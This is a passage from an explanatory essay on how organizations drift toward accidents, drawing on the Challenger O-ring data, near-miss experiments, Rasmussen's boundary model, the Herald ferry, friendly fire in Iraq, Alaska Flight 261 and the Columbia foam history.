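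Then cracks appeared in the turbine blades, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. NASA made 1,375 seconds the limit. The answer to objections that this dropped the factor of two was that one turbine had run for 3,800 seconds without cracks, and half of that was 1,900, so the limit was conservative. Feynman rejected this argument. Two other turbines that had run at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them. The new rule let blades run for as long as a cracked blade had run, instead of half as long. The last inspection in that test to find no cracks was at 1,100 seconds, so the cracks could have started well before 1,375. Later tests found some at 1,150.

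Finally, some people argued that only a broken blade, not a cracked one, should count as a failure. By that definition no engine had ever failed. Feynman conceded that this might be a sound way to run an engine, since mechanics could inspect the blades between flights and replace cracked ones. But it relied on cracks always growing too slowly to break a blade in one mission, and the evidence for that was three engines that had run for long periods with a few cracked blades. With three successes and no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 63%.

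Officials also claimed a "safety factor of three" for the O-rings, because the erosion on flight 51-C was only a third as deep as the cut that had made a ring fail in a test. Feynman compared this to a new bridge that develops a crack a third of the way through a beam under the load its engineers expected. The bridge would not have a safety factor of three, because its designers had not meant the beam to crack at all. He also criticized the formula Thiokol used to predict erosion. The formula was a curve fitted to data on a similar material, and some of the points were twice the fitted value and others half, so erosion twice as deep as predicted should not have surprised anyone.

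Feynman found one group at NASA that had not lowered its standards. The programmers who wrote the shuttle's flight software had a separate team test each new version the way a hostile customer would. They treated any error found in those tests as very serious and studied how it had arisen. Only about six such errors had been found. Because the team tried to make the software fail, it could learn from failures before anyone flew.

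### When the margin shrinks during the run

The 11.7% bound assumes that the risk stays the same from flight to flight, but drift changes it. Suppose many organizations fly the same kind of vehicle. Each begins with a 0.1% risk of disaster on its first flight and takes each safe return as a reason to trim its safety margin a little, so the risk grows by 20% from one flight to the next. It is about 0.5% on the tenth flight and about 3% on the twentieth. Multiplying the chances of surviving each flight shows that about 67% of the organizations complete 24 flights without a disaster. Those organizations then face a risk of nearly 8% on the next flight, about 80 times the risk they started with.

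Two-thirds of the managers in this example would never have lost a vehicle. They would have had the same record if the risk had stayed at 0.1%.

This is an illustration and not an estimate for the shuttle. Nobody has measured a risk growing by 20% per flight, and the growth rate does nearly all the work:

| Growth in risk per flight | Organizations with a clean record after 24 flights | Risk on flight 25 |
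|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 92% | 1% |
| 20% | 67% | 8% |
| 30% | 12% | 54% |

At 30% growth, most organizations would have had an accident well before flight 24, and at 10% their risk would still be modest. Growth rates in between are dangerous because the margin shrinks fast enough to matter but slowly enough that most organizations have not yet had an accident. At 20% growth, the standard bound also soon becomes misleading. After 26 flights without an accident, it is 10.9%, while the true risk of the next flight is 11.4%. Each further success lowers the bound while the true risk rises.

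Risk can also fall with experience, as the engine failures suggest. A clean record alone cannot show whether a program is learning or wearing away its safety margin. That requires other evidence, such as the boosters NASA recovered from the sea.

### What NASA could have learned from the damaged rings

In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley asked what a statistician could have concluded from these boosters before the Challenger launch. In their introduction, which Cherry reprints in *Challenger*, a University of Waterloo teaching handout, they pose the question that had troubled people on the teleconference: "What would have constituted proof that it was unsafe to launch?" They thought the answer had to be a probability.

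The people on the teleconference before the Challenger launch had data from 23 flights. Each flight had six primary O-rings in its field joints, and the listing in Simonoff (1999) shows heat damage to nine of the 138 rings, on seven flights. The participants plotted those seven flights against temperature and saw a rough U shape, with two damaged rings at 53°F, two at 75°F and one on each flight in between. They concluded that temperature had no clear effect. The textbook chapter *Case study* fits a straight line to the same points and gets a flat one.

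The 16 undamaged flights all launched at 66°F or warmer. With them included, the data show damage on all four flights below 65°F but on only three of the 19 above it. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is about 1 in 250. To know whether cold made damage more likely, the engineers needed to compare the damage rates of cold and warm flights, but they had left out the undamaged flights because they thought these held no information about temperature. Cherry speculates that if the 75°F flight had come back with one damaged ring instead of two, the right-hand side of the U would have been lower, and the group might have read even the incomplete plot correctly.

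Dalal and his colleagues used logistic regression, a standard way to relate a yes-or-no outcome to a measured quantity. It assumes that the log odds of damage change linearly with temperature: log(p/(1 − p)) = a + b × temperature, where p is the chance of damage. Fitted to the 138 rings, it gives each ring about a 5% chance of damage at 70°F, 26% at 53°F and 82% at 31°F, the temperature they used for the launch. So they would have expected damage to about five of Challenger's six primary field-joint rings.

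Some retellings confuse damage to a ring with the loss of a shuttle. BYU-Idaho's teaching page, for example, reports a probability of 0.9996 at 31°F and calls failure certain, but its model predicts whether a flight will have any damaged ring. To estimate the probability of a disaster, Dalal and his colleagues multiplied the probabilities that hot gas would erode the primary ring, get past it, and erode the secondary ring, and that the secondary ring would then fail. They put the probability of a catastrophic field-joint failure at 31°F at 13% or more. Waiting until the joints reached 60°F would have cut it to about 2%.

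The 13% deserves some caution. The coldest earlier flight was at 53°F, so the model had to extend its curve 22 degrees beyond any data, and the later links in the chain depended on very few cases. The statistician Michael Lavine made this objection in *Problems in Extrapolation Illustrated with Space Shuttle O-Ring Data* (1991). Textbook versions of the data also differ, according to the University of Toronto's *Analysis of the Challenger O-Ring Failure Data*. Still, the analysis used only data from before the accident, and the engineers had already identified temperature as the problem that evening, so it was more than hindsight. Even if the true risk was a few percent, it was thousands of times the official figure. After the accident, a National Academies committee reviewing NASA's risk methods used the same O-ring data as an example of what trend analysis could do.

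### How success changes people's confidence

In their 1988 article *Challenger: Fine-Tuning the Odds Until Something Breaks*, the organizational researchers William Starbuck and Frances Milliken set out three theories by which people at NASA might have reasoned from one flight to the next. In the first, a success leaves the chance of the next success unchanged, as with a coin toss. In the second, a success makes the next one less likely because people grow complacent, while a failure makes them work harder and fix things. In the third, a success makes the next one more likely because it shows that the people and their equipment are good at the job.

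All three can be true in different settings. A team that flies a new machine does get better with practice. The trouble comes when people believe that success is making them safer while they use it as a reason to cut safety margins. Starbuck and Milliken (1988), in *Challenger*, called this "fine-tuning". Engineers and managers want partly different things, and both are trying to learn from experience. After each safe flight, some part of the margin looks unnecessary, so they trim it. Starbuck and Milliken argued that this lowers the real odds of success and continues until something serious fails. Their account matches the imaginary organizations above, in which confidence and danger rise together. But it is an interpretation of one disaster, and experiments are needed to show whether people reason this way.

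### Experiments on near misses

In one experiment in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager in charge of an uncrewed spacecraft. The manager had made some questionable decisions, such as skipping an investigation of a possible design flaw because time was short. Everyone read about the same decisions, but the ending varied. In one version the mission succeeded. In another, the flaw caused a problem, but the spacecraft survived because the sun happened to be in a favourable position. In the third, the sun was in the wrong place and the mission failed. Participants rated the manager whose spacecraft survived by luck about as highly as the one whose mission succeeded, and both much higher than the one whose mission failed.

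A second set of experiments tested whether luck also changes what people do next. Participants operated a simulated Mars rover and decided each day whether to drive or stay put. They learned that a severe dust storm was almost certain and that driving through it carried a 40% chance of catastrophic wheel failure. According to the paper's supplement, half of them also read a single added paragraph saying that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2011), an article for managers by Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen, reported that three-quarters of those who had read about the earlier storms chose to drive, compared with 13% of the others.

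Both groups said they knew that the rover had a 40% chance of breaking down in each storm, but they differed in how comfortable they were with that risk. Dillon and Tinsley distinguish this "felt" risk from the risk a person has calculated, and conclude that near misses lower felt risk even when calculated risk stays the same. The drivers could reasonably have lowered the 40% estimate, since a rover with that risk would survive three storms only 22% of the time and one that had done so might be sturdier than the engineers thought, but they did not lower it.

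Near misses do not always encourage people to take more risk. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) limits the term to good outcomes that depended on chance, which excludes disasters averted by a heroic last-minute effort. Its participants, who had different levels of experience, made decisions about evacuating a house before a hurricane, taking a cruise in hurricane season and running an oil rig in the path of a storm. People who saw an earlier near miss as a disaster that had not happened took more risk, while those who saw it as a disaster that had almost happened took more precautions.

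A homeowner whose house survived three hurricanes might think the house is strong. If she remembers that a falling tree missed her bedroom by a few feet, she might think it was lucky. Researchers call the first interpretation "resilient" and the second "vulnerable". AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, an article for workplace safety specialists, points out that these are two ways of seeing an event, not two types of event. It also calls the research "unequivocal" that people find near misses more reassuring than alarming, which is too strong, because describing a near miss differently can reverse the effect.

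A chart that NASA reproduces from the commission's evidence is an example of the reassuring reading. It lists erosion in 6 of 171 field joints and 16 of 57 nozzle joints, with a note that the primary ring in every field joint "sealed effectively even with erosion". The chart describes the backup ring in the 51-B nozzle joint in almost the same words, though Boisjoly cited that near miss as a warning in his memo to Lund.

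People may also differ in how they tend to interpret near misses. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a questionnaire that measures this tendency. The study tested 21 questions on 298 people recruited online, kept the ten that worked best, and found that the scores helped predict how the same people responded to a near miss in a disaster story. An overview on PreventionWeb, a website on disaster risk, concludes that people will interpret the same facts about a hazard differently depending on the near misses they have lived through. It says researchers still needed to study groups in which some members had seen a vulnerable near miss and others a resilient one, which was roughly the situation on the Challenger teleconference.

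These experiments are limited because the decisions were hypothetical and the same few researchers ran most of the studies. Some evidence from outside the laboratory supports them, though it comes from the same circle. In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (2016), Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley analysed the records of US airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines improved after accidents, including those of other airlines, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses without a clear sign of danger. That is roughly what the experiments would predict, and it matters because a slowly eroding safety margin tends to produce near misses of this last kind.

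### Rare disasters and hot stoves

Experience can mislead people even without near misses. Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev tested this in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004). One of their problems offered a choice between a sure loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse, with an average loss of 3.2 points. Some participants read a description of the two options. Others saw only two buttons on a screen and could press each as often as they liked to see its outcomes before making one choice that counted.

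Of the people who read the description, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned by pressing buttons. People who had only sampled the options also tended to pass up rare gains. In both cases they chose as though the rare outcome were less likely than it was.

Much of this comes from small samples. The typical participant pressed the buttons only about 15 times in all, seven or eight times per button. A person who tries the gamble seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing the loss, in which case the gamble looks risk-free. A 1% risk of an accident on each shuttle flight was even easier to miss, because the chance of no accident in 24 flights was 79%.

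Dirk Wulff, Max Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig later pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (2018). They confirmed that people choose differently when they learn from experience than from a description, and found that small samples were the largest cause of this gap. But the gap depended heavily on the kind of problem, and some of it remained when participants had seen the rare event as often as its probability implied. This is much firmer evidence than exists for near misses, but it concerns individuals playing for small stakes, whereas a shuttle program employs engineers to think about events nobody has seen.

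Experience can also make people too cautious. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001), by Jerker Denrell and James March, calls this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, nor on a cold one. Suppose a factory tries a new inspection method that is better than the old one on average but goes badly 40% of the time. If managers drop it whenever the first trial goes badly, 40% of such factories will reject a better method and never find out, because they have stopped collecting evidence. Factories whose first trial goes well keep using the method and learn how well it works, which tends to correct any excess optimism.

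Denrell and March showed in simulations that abandoning options after bad results leads to a bias against anything risky or new. They also found that slower or less precise learning reduces this bias because people give an option more chances before they abandon it, but they also stay longer with bad options.

Experience can thus make people reckless or timid, depending on how often the bad outcome occurs and whether they keep going. If disaster is rare and the activity continues, most people will see only successes and become too confident. If bad results are common, or one happens early, and people respond by stopping, they will become and remain too cautious. The correction that Denrell and March describe for mistaken optimism works well when a failure means a few faulty parts in a factory, but badly when the first failure kills seven people.

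Before January 1986, NASA kept flying the shuttle and had no shuttle accidents to learn from. After the Challenger accident, it did not launch another shuttle for 32 months. *Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (UT News, 2016) reports research by Polidoro, of the University of Texas at Austin. He found that a serious error shifts an organization's attention to safety, but this effect weakens over time and other activities take priority until they lead to another error. In his explanation, an organization cannot give equal attention to safety and to its other goals, such as profit, so it swings between them.

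## How pressure for efficiency moves work toward the limit of safety

Rasmussen examined how safety competes with other goals in the choices people make on an ordinary working day. He distrusted broken rules as an explanation for accidents, so he borrowed an approach from physics. A physicist can predict how a gas will behave from the walls of its container and the pressure differences inside it, without following individual molecules. Rasmussen wanted to describe work in the same way, by its limits and the pressures within them.

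### Three boundaries and two gradients

Every job leaves some choices open. A nurse handing out medicines on a ward has to give each patient the right drug at roughly the right time. But she can choose her route between the beds, prepare the doses one at a time or several together, and decide whether to check the wristband of a patient she has known for a week. Rasmussen called the range of ways to do a job the "space of possibilities".

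Three boundaries enclose this space. Beyond the boundary of economic failure, the work costs more than the organization can afford, and the hospital closes the ward. Beyond the boundary of unacceptable workload, the staff cannot keep up. Beyond the boundary of safe operation, which Rasmussen called the boundary of functionally acceptable performance, the ward gives a patient the wrong drug.

Two gradients act on work inside the space. Managers create a cost gradient through budgets and targets that favour methods taking less money or time. Workers create an effort gradient by favouring less tiring methods. The cost gradient pushes work away from economic failure, and the effort gradient pushes it away from overload. Together they push it toward the boundary of safe operation, although nobody wants less safety. A nurse who prepares six patients' doses together walks much less and may let the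 ward manage with one fewer nurse, but she is also more likely to mix up two cups.

People find easier methods partly by accident. A trolley goes missing or a colleague calls in sick, and a nurse has to do her round differently that day. Rasmussen compared these small variations to Brownian movement, the random motion of particles in a gas. Random variation alone would leave working methods scattered around their starting point. But people repeat the variations that save them trouble and drop the others, so their methods gradually shift toward less effort.

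A supervisor who compares one month with the next could miss this drift because random variation hides it over short periods. Suppose that each week a ward's methods have a 55% chance of moving one step toward the boundary and a 45% chance of moving one step away. After ten weeks, the average ward is one step closer, but chance typically moves a ward about three steps either way. After 400 weeks, or nearly eight years, the average ward is 40 steps closer, while chance typically moves a ward only about 20 steps either way.

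Safety campaigns counteract the pressure for efficiency. In Rasmussen's diagram they create a "counter gradient", which leaves room for error by moving the limit that people perceive away from the real one. He thought this worked only while the campaign kept up its pressure. Hospital staff feel the effects of their ward's budget and the length of its corridors every day, but they eventually stop noticing a safety poster. He concluded that the struggle for a good safety culture would never end.

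Rasmussen based this model on decades of field studies and on reports of major accidents. He did not measure the gradients, and his diagram has no scales. The model explains why work should tend to move toward the boundary, but it does not predict how fast a particular hospital or shipping line will reach it.

### Why a missing safeguard goes unnoticed

Designers of hazardous systems usually rely on several safeguards, so that one failure does no harm. A pharmacist checks the prescription, a nurse checks the label, and a scanner compares the label with the patient's wristband. If the nurse skips her check, the patient is usually unharmed, because the pharmacist nearly always sends the right drug. Neither she nor the pharmacist sees any sign that a safeguard is missing, and the pharmacist may be working faster because he expects her to check.

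Rasmussen concluded from this that the safe limit for one person's conduct depends on which safeguards other people have already let slip, and that person usually has no way to find out. He also concluded that layered defences are likely to decay over time when pressure to save money dominates. The remaining layers still protect people when one layer fails or someone makes a mistake, so nobody sees a sign that anything is wrong.

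He illustrated this with the loss of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a British car ferry. On March 6, 1987, it left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. The sea flooded the vehicle deck and the ship capsized within minutes, killing 193 people. The crewman whose job was to close the doors was asleep in his cabin, and an investigator looking for an error could have stopped there.

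Rasmussen's diagram of the causes begins much earlier and includes several departments and outside firms. The ship was less stable because the shipyard had added heavy equipment, truck companies routinely overloaded their vehicles, and the people managing passengers let too many aboard. The company had also moved the *Herald* from the Calais route to Zeebrugge, where the berth was different. To lower the upper vehicle deck to the ramp there, the crew had to pump water into tanks at the bow, which made the ship sit low at the front. Managers were also pressing crews to leave on time, and under that pressure the crew developed working patterns and rules of thumb that were unsafe in the new port.

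Each decision saved money or time for the people who made it. An investigator working back from the wreck can easily trace how the decisions combined, but the manager who let extra passengers aboard had no reason to think about the height of a ramp in Belgium. Rasmussen inferred that in such a system, a normal variation in somebody's behaviour eventually triggers an accident, and that if a safety measure had prevented that variation, some other cause would have triggered an accident later. This is hard to test. The company's captains had asked for a light on the bridge to show whether the doors were closed. The light would probably have saved the *Herald*, but nobody can know whether another accident would have followed.

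The pressure also affected the bodies that were supposed to oversee shipowners. Rasmussen mapped the conflicts among them in a second diagram, based on accidents to tankers and ferries. In the depressed shipping market of the 1980s, competition kept underwriters and national authorities from acting as checks on the industry. Shipowners influenced the classification societies, the private organizations that certify ships as sound. Designers and shipyards kept to established practice while ships were changing quickly.

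### A working limit that moves

Rasmussen later applied the model to hospitals with Richard Cook, an anaesthetist in Chicago. *Going solid* (Cook and Rasmussen, 2005) describes how organizations deal with a boundary they cannot see. They set a working limit, which Cook and Rasmussen called the marginal boundary, some distance short of where they think the boundary lies. When people notice that work has passed this limit, they treat the event as a near miss and hurry to bring the work back. Staying far inside the limit is costly and tiring, so most work settles close to it.

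The working limit usually moves inward in one jump after a painful and well-publicized accident. During a long period without accidents, it creeps outward because people sometimes cross it on purpose and find that nothing goes wrong. Cook and Rasmussen called this "flirting with the margin". After enough harmless crossings, people regularly work in what used to be the forbidden zone. Vaughan found the same shift of baseline in the reviews of the shuttle's O-rings, but the working limit can shift without a review or a document.

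They also described how work can reach the boundary suddenly. "Going solid" is nuclear engineers' slang for a boiler that has filled completely with water, leaving no steam to cushion changes in pressure, so that the boiler abruptly becomes hard to control. A hospital loses its cushion when every bed is full. In one of their cases, surgeons finishing an operation could not send their patient to the recovery room because it was full. A patient there needed an intensive care bed, which was occupied by someone well enough for an ordinary ward. The ward bed was occupied by a man who was ready to go home and waiting for a relative to collect him.

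One hospital was so full that a relative's late arrival held up an operating room. It stayed that full for about five weeks, while senior managers became involved in decisions about individual beds. The hospital had a financial reason to stay full, because each additional patient helps to pay for the building and equipment. In Cook and Rasmussen's model, the risk depends on how close the work is to the boundary and how far it can move at once. Filling the last bed makes both worse, because a full hospital is near its working limit and a small delay can spread through the whole building.

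### When separate groups drift apart

Scott Snook, an American army officer and organizational scholar, revised Rasmussen's account in *Friendly Fire* (2000). He studied an accident in northern Iraq, where American forces were enforcing a no-fly zone. On April 14, 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters in clear daylight, killing all 26 people aboard. The crew of a radar plane responsible for controlling aircraft in the area did not stop the fighters.

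Snook used the term practical drift for the slow separation of local practice from written procedure. Rasmussen described a single operation approaching a limit, whereas Snook described several groups that each departed from a common rule in their own way and so moved apart. Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's *The Anatomy of Drift*, which compares the theories, attributes the drift in Snook's account to "uncoupling", meaning that local units adapt central rules to suit their own circumstances.

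Inside the no-fly zone, the helicopter crews habitually stayed on the radio frequency meant for flights outside it and used the wrong electronic identification code. A rule required fighters to sweep the zone before any other aircraft entered, but the helicopters no longer waited for them. The fighter pilots still believed they were the first to enter that morning. The controllers on the radar plane had come to treat the helicopters as largely outside their responsibility. The operation had flown for about three years with habits like these without a fighter shooting at a friendly aircraft.

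In Snook's explanation of the accident, planners write rules for the worst case, in which every group depends closely on the others. On most days the groups depend on each other much less, so the full rules seem excessive, and each group replaces them with whatever works for its own task. Then a rare situation brings the groups together again. Each group expects the others to follow the written rules, although it no longer does so itself.

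In this account, the danger comes more from the mismatch between groups than from any one group's habits. The helicopter crews' use of the radio was safe as long as nobody needed to reach them on the other frequency. An inspector could have visited each unit, found competent people with sensible routines, and missed the problem. Rules that seemed impractical were enough to make Snook's groups drift, even without pressure to save money.

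### Dekker's drift into failure

Sidney Dekker combined the ideas of Rasmussen, Vaughan and Snook under the name "drift into failure". In *Why we need new accident models*, he called it the greatest remaining risk in otherwise safe aerospace systems. His main example is Alaska Airlines Flight 261, an MD-80 airliner that crashed into the Pacific off California in January 2000, killing all 88 people aboard.

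The horizontal part of an MD-80's tail tilts to keep the aircraft level. A motor moves it up or down by turning a long screw through a nut. The nut's thread carries about 5,000 pounds, so mechanics have to keep it greased and measure how far it has worn. On Flight 261, the thread wore through. The tail swung far out of its normal range, and the pilots could no longer control the aircraft.

When the aircraft's predecessor, the DC-9, entered service in the 1960s, its manufacturer recommended greasing the screw every 300 to 350 flight hours. Over the following decades, committees of manufacturers, airlines and regulators revised the schedules, and Alaska Airlines lengthened its intervals step by step.

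| Date | Flight hours between greasings | Flight hours between wear checks |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's early advice | 300–350 | 3,600 |
| 1985 | 700 | 5,000 |
| 1987 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 1988 | 1,000 | 6,400 |
| 1991 | 1,200 | 6,400 |
| 1994 | 1,600 | 6,400 |
| 1996 | 2,550 | 9,550 |

By 1996, the greasing interval was about eight times the original one. But after 1985, no single change lengthened it by more than 60%, and several were side effects of other decisions. In 1991, for example, the airline extended the time between routine inspections, which also lengthened the greasing interval because greasing was due at every eighth inspection. The last change replaced the flight-hour limit with an eight-month limit, which was about 2,550 flight hours at Alaska's rate of use.

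Dekker attributes this kind of drift to an imbalance in feedback. An airline can see immediately how much money it saves by greasing a screw less often, but not how much safety it gives up, and each safe landing seems to show that it gave up none. The next time the airline extends the greasing interval, it starts from the new one, so the change again looks small. Starbuck and Milliken had earlier described the same reasoning at NASA, which they called fine-tuning.

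The wear checks could have corrected this, but mechanics only had to compare the looseness between nut and screw with the limit of 0.040 inch. They did not have to record the measurement or report it to the manufacturer, so no one could follow the wear from one check to the next. In 1997, the looseness on the aircraft that later crashed was exactly 0.040 inch, and the rules did not make clear what to do at that value. The airline had no replacement parts in stock at that site. Six days later, after another check had given a better reading, it put the aircraft back into service with the old parts.

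Dekker stresses that the regulator agreed to the longer intervals between wear checks and that nobody broke a rule in extending them. But longer intervals cannot explain a greasing that mechanics skipped or did badly. The recovered screw carried no evidence of adequate greasing at the last scheduled time, and it may have gone more than 5,000 hours without fresh grease. Dekker attributes this to the working conditions. Mechanics often greased the screw outdoors at night, standing in the basket of a lift truck and reaching through panels with room for one hand. The mechanic responsible for the last greasing had taken to wearing a head lamp.

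These conditions were normal, so nobody reported them. Dekker argued more generally that in very safe systems, "incidents do not precede accidents. Normal work does." If so, near misses may not keep work within its limits. In Cook and Rasmussen's model, people pull back when they notice they have crossed the working limit. Alaska Airlines' mechanics had no crossing to notice, because the limit had moved with the practice. Whether drift stops before an accident depends on how often people recognize a warning and how strongly they respond.

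### Simulating the drift

J. Bradley Morrison and Robert Wears turned Rasmussen's diagram into equations in *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, which they presented at a conference in 2017 and published in *Cognition, Technology & Work* in 2021. They used system dynamics, a method for simulating quantities that affect one another in loops, as a thermostat and the temperature of a room do.

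A simplified model places an operation on a single line from more safety to less. Its variables include the operation's position, the working safety limit below it, an efficiency boundary above it, and the pressure from each side. Variation in daily work is represented by excursions, in which the operation briefly moves toward danger. In *Dynamic Safety Modelling for Ship Management Performance*, Nizar, Nakamura and colleagues (2022) explain how these variables interact and extend the model to shipping.

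Some of the feedback loops keep the operation where it is. If it comes close to the working safety limit, the pressure for safety rises and pushes it back. If it moves far from the limit, it becomes expensive, and the pressure for efficiency pushes it toward the limit again. Two other loops are self-reinforcing. When an excursion crosses the working limit without an accident, the limit moves to a riskier position, which weakens the pressure for safety and lets the operation settle at a less safe level. The efficiency boundary also moves, because managers who have run the operation cheaply for a while without an accident treat the lower cost as normal and expect further savings. In this model, a hospital that got through a winter with fewer nurses would plan the next winter around the smaller number.

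In a range of scenarios, the simulation reproduced the behaviour Rasmussen described, including operations that gradually came to run at very high risk of catastrophic failure. This shows that the mechanisms he proposed are enough to produce drift, but not that real organizations drift for these reasons, because the modellers built the mechanisms in.

Nizar and colleagues then modeled a ship's managers and crew separately. In their version, pressure for efficiency increases the crew's workload, and an overloaded crew takes shortcuts. Crews often hide these shortcuts from the managers ashore. The researchers compared a scenario in which managers knew only part of the crew's departure from safe practice with one in which they knew all of it and adjusted their pressure accordingly. They ran each scenario 100 times for each simulation length.

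| Simulated period | Average accidents, managers partly informed | Average accidents, managers fully informed | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.40 | 0.26 | 35% |
| 4 years | 3.12 | 1.84 | 41% |
| 10 years | 8.56 | 4.99 | 42% |
| 15 years | 13.10 | 7.79 | 41% |

The partly informed company has 0.40 accidents in its first year. The rate then stays at about 0.9 a year up to the fifteenth year, calculated by subtracting the shorter runs from the longer ones. So in this simulation, the operation drifts quickly from its safe starting point and then levels off. A fully informed company also drifts, but levels off at 0.5 to 0.6 accidents a year. Better information leaves the pressures in place but makes managers respond to them earlier.

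The percentages depend on the model's assumptions. The model has no physical units and uses no data from real ships, so a shipping company should not expect to cut its accidents by 41%. But the comparison suggests that letting managers see how people actually do the work could reduce accidents without requiring anyone to give up efficiency as a goal.

Regulators can drift as well. The simulation in *Model documentation Confidence Trap Resubmission*, a supplement to a paper on man-made disasters, begins with a new type of aircraft or plant that breaks down often. Engineers learn from the breakdowns, and common failures become rare. This improvement drives the later trouble. In the equations, the risk that people perceive moves toward a level set by the frequency of common failures. The likelihood of a disaster moves toward a different quantity,

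G = S* − O × (I / S*),

where S* is ideal safety, O is the safety of the operator's actual work and I is the safety of the industry's standards. If S* is 1 and the other two are both 0.9, the gap G is 0.19. If both slip to 0.7, it is 0.51, even if small breakdowns are as rare as ever.

Perceived risk and real risk can therefore move in opposite directions. As breakdowns become rare, the regulator comes to trust the operator and agrees to relax the measures that would limit the damage from a serious failure. Meanwhile, the operator sacrifices safety for productivity, and the industry stops updating its standards because they seem adequate. A disaster occurs in the simulation when its likelihood exceeds the remaining capacity to prevent it. Until then, only whistleblowers can raise the perceived risk. The model has 43 parameters and could probably be made to fit many histories, but it explains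 how a company could become more reliable day to day while becoming more likely to have a disaster.

### Where erosion and correction balance

A much smaller calculation contains the essential argument. Suppose that an operation has some safety margin and that each quiet period, such as a week, reduces the margin by an amount d, because people trim what seems unnecessary. Each near miss alarms them, and they restore an amount r. Near misses become more likely as the margin shrinks. Let p be the probability of a near miss in a given week. The average change in the margin over a week is then

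r × p − d × (1 − p).

The safety margin stops changing on average when p = d/(d + r), where p is the chance of a near miss in a given period, d is how much people trim the margin in a period without one, and r is how much they restore after one. The margin tends to return to this balance because near misses are rarer when it is wider, so people trim more than they restore, and the reverse happens when it is narrower.

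If d is 1 and r is 9, the operation settles where near misses occur in one week out of ten. If people become less alarmed and restore only 1 after each near miss, near misses settle at every other week. The effect on accidents may be much larger. If an accident requires three independent safeguards to fail in the same week, each with the same probability p as a near miss, the weekly probability of an accident is p cubed, which rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 8.

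| Margin restored after a near miss (d = 1) | Weeks with a near miss | Weeks with an accident | Average time between accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | 0.1% | 19 years |
| 4 | 20% | 0.8% | 2.4 years |
| 2 | 33% | 3.7% | 6 months |
| 1 | 50% | 12.5% | 8 weeks |

Between the first row and the last, near misses become five times as frequent and accidents 125 times as frequent. The factor of 125 assumes that three safeguards must fail to cause an accident. If only two had to fail, the factor would be 25. In either case, an organization that sees its near misses double should expect its risk of an accident to have more than doubled.

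Only the ratio of r to d affects where the operation settles. An organization that trims its margin twice as fast but responds twice as strongly to each near miss ends up in the same place. This also means that better equipment may not make an organization safer for long. If new equipment halves the chance of a near miss at any given margin, people have more quiet weeks, trim more, and drift until near misses are as frequent as before. Cook and Rasmussen thought the benefits of hospital computer systems might be lost this way, as the working limit crept outward.

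People also have to notice the near miss. If they don't, the margin shrinks as it does in a quiet week. The balance moves to p = d/(q × (d + r)), where q is the share of near misses they notice. With d at 1, r at 9 and q at one half, near misses occur in 20% of weeks instead of 10%, and accidents become eight times as frequent. With r at 1 and q still at one half, the margin reaches a balance only when near misses occur every week. Dekker described this situation at Alaska Airlines, where mechanics had stopped regarding anything about the work as a warning.

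The balance also disappears if people find near misses reassuring, as participants did in Dillon and Tinsley's rover experiments. In the equation, r would then be negative, so near misses would shrink the margin, as quiet weeks do, and only an accident could stop the drift.

The values of d and r are harder to obtain for a real organization than for this example. Krasnovsky (2026), in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen*, discusses this problem for software systems, where engineers already record a great deal about daily operation. Many of the useful signals are shares of a whole, such as the shares of a team's effort spent on new features and on repairs. When one share rises, the others have to fall, so ordinary anomaly detection can flag a harmless trade-off as a growing risk. The software's structure also changes so often that a model of normal operation can be out of date before the rare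 event it was meant to predict occurs.

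## Other accidents, and the objections to the theory

Vaughan developed the idea of normalization of deviance from a single accident. NASA's loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 was an obvious second test. The two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX were a harder test because they involved a private company and its regulator.

### Columbia, 2003

About 82 seconds after Columbia lifted off on January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external tank, which held the fuel for the main engines, and hit the left wing. A case study by NASA (2011) describes the foam as about two feet long and moving at more than 400 miles per hour relative to the shuttle. On February 1, hot gas entered the damaged wing during re-entry and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven people aboard.

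The designers had not meant the tank to shed foam. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), they required the shuttle's heat shield to withstand only impacts below 0.006 foot-pounds, about the energy of a penny dropped one foot. On the first flight, in 1981, debris damaged so many tiles that technicians replaced more than 300. Engineers said they would have struggled to clear the shuttle to fly if they had expected this damage. Later flights came back with an average of 143 dents.

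The largest pieces of foam came from the left bipod ramp, a hand-sculpted wedge over one of the fittings that joined the tank to the shuttle. NASA's labels for damage from foam and other debris became milder over the years.

| Date | What happened | How NASA classified it |
|---|---|---|
| June 1983 | First known loss of foam from the ramp | An anomaly, closed once technicians had repaired the tiles |
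| December 1988 | Debris from a booster knocks off a tile and leaves 707 dents | An anomaly, closed because the next booster had a better coating |
| June 1992 | A 26-inch piece of the ramp causes the largest area of tile damage so far | "Accepted flight risk" in one office, not a safety issue in another |
| 1993 | Foam comes off the tank on two flights | "In-family", meaning within past experience |
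| October 2002 | A 12-inch piece of the ramp dents a booster | No anomaly, only an "action" to find the cause |

The 1988 flight was a near miss. The missing tile happened to cover a thick aluminium plate, and the mission's commander later told the Board that the shuttle might otherwise have burned through.

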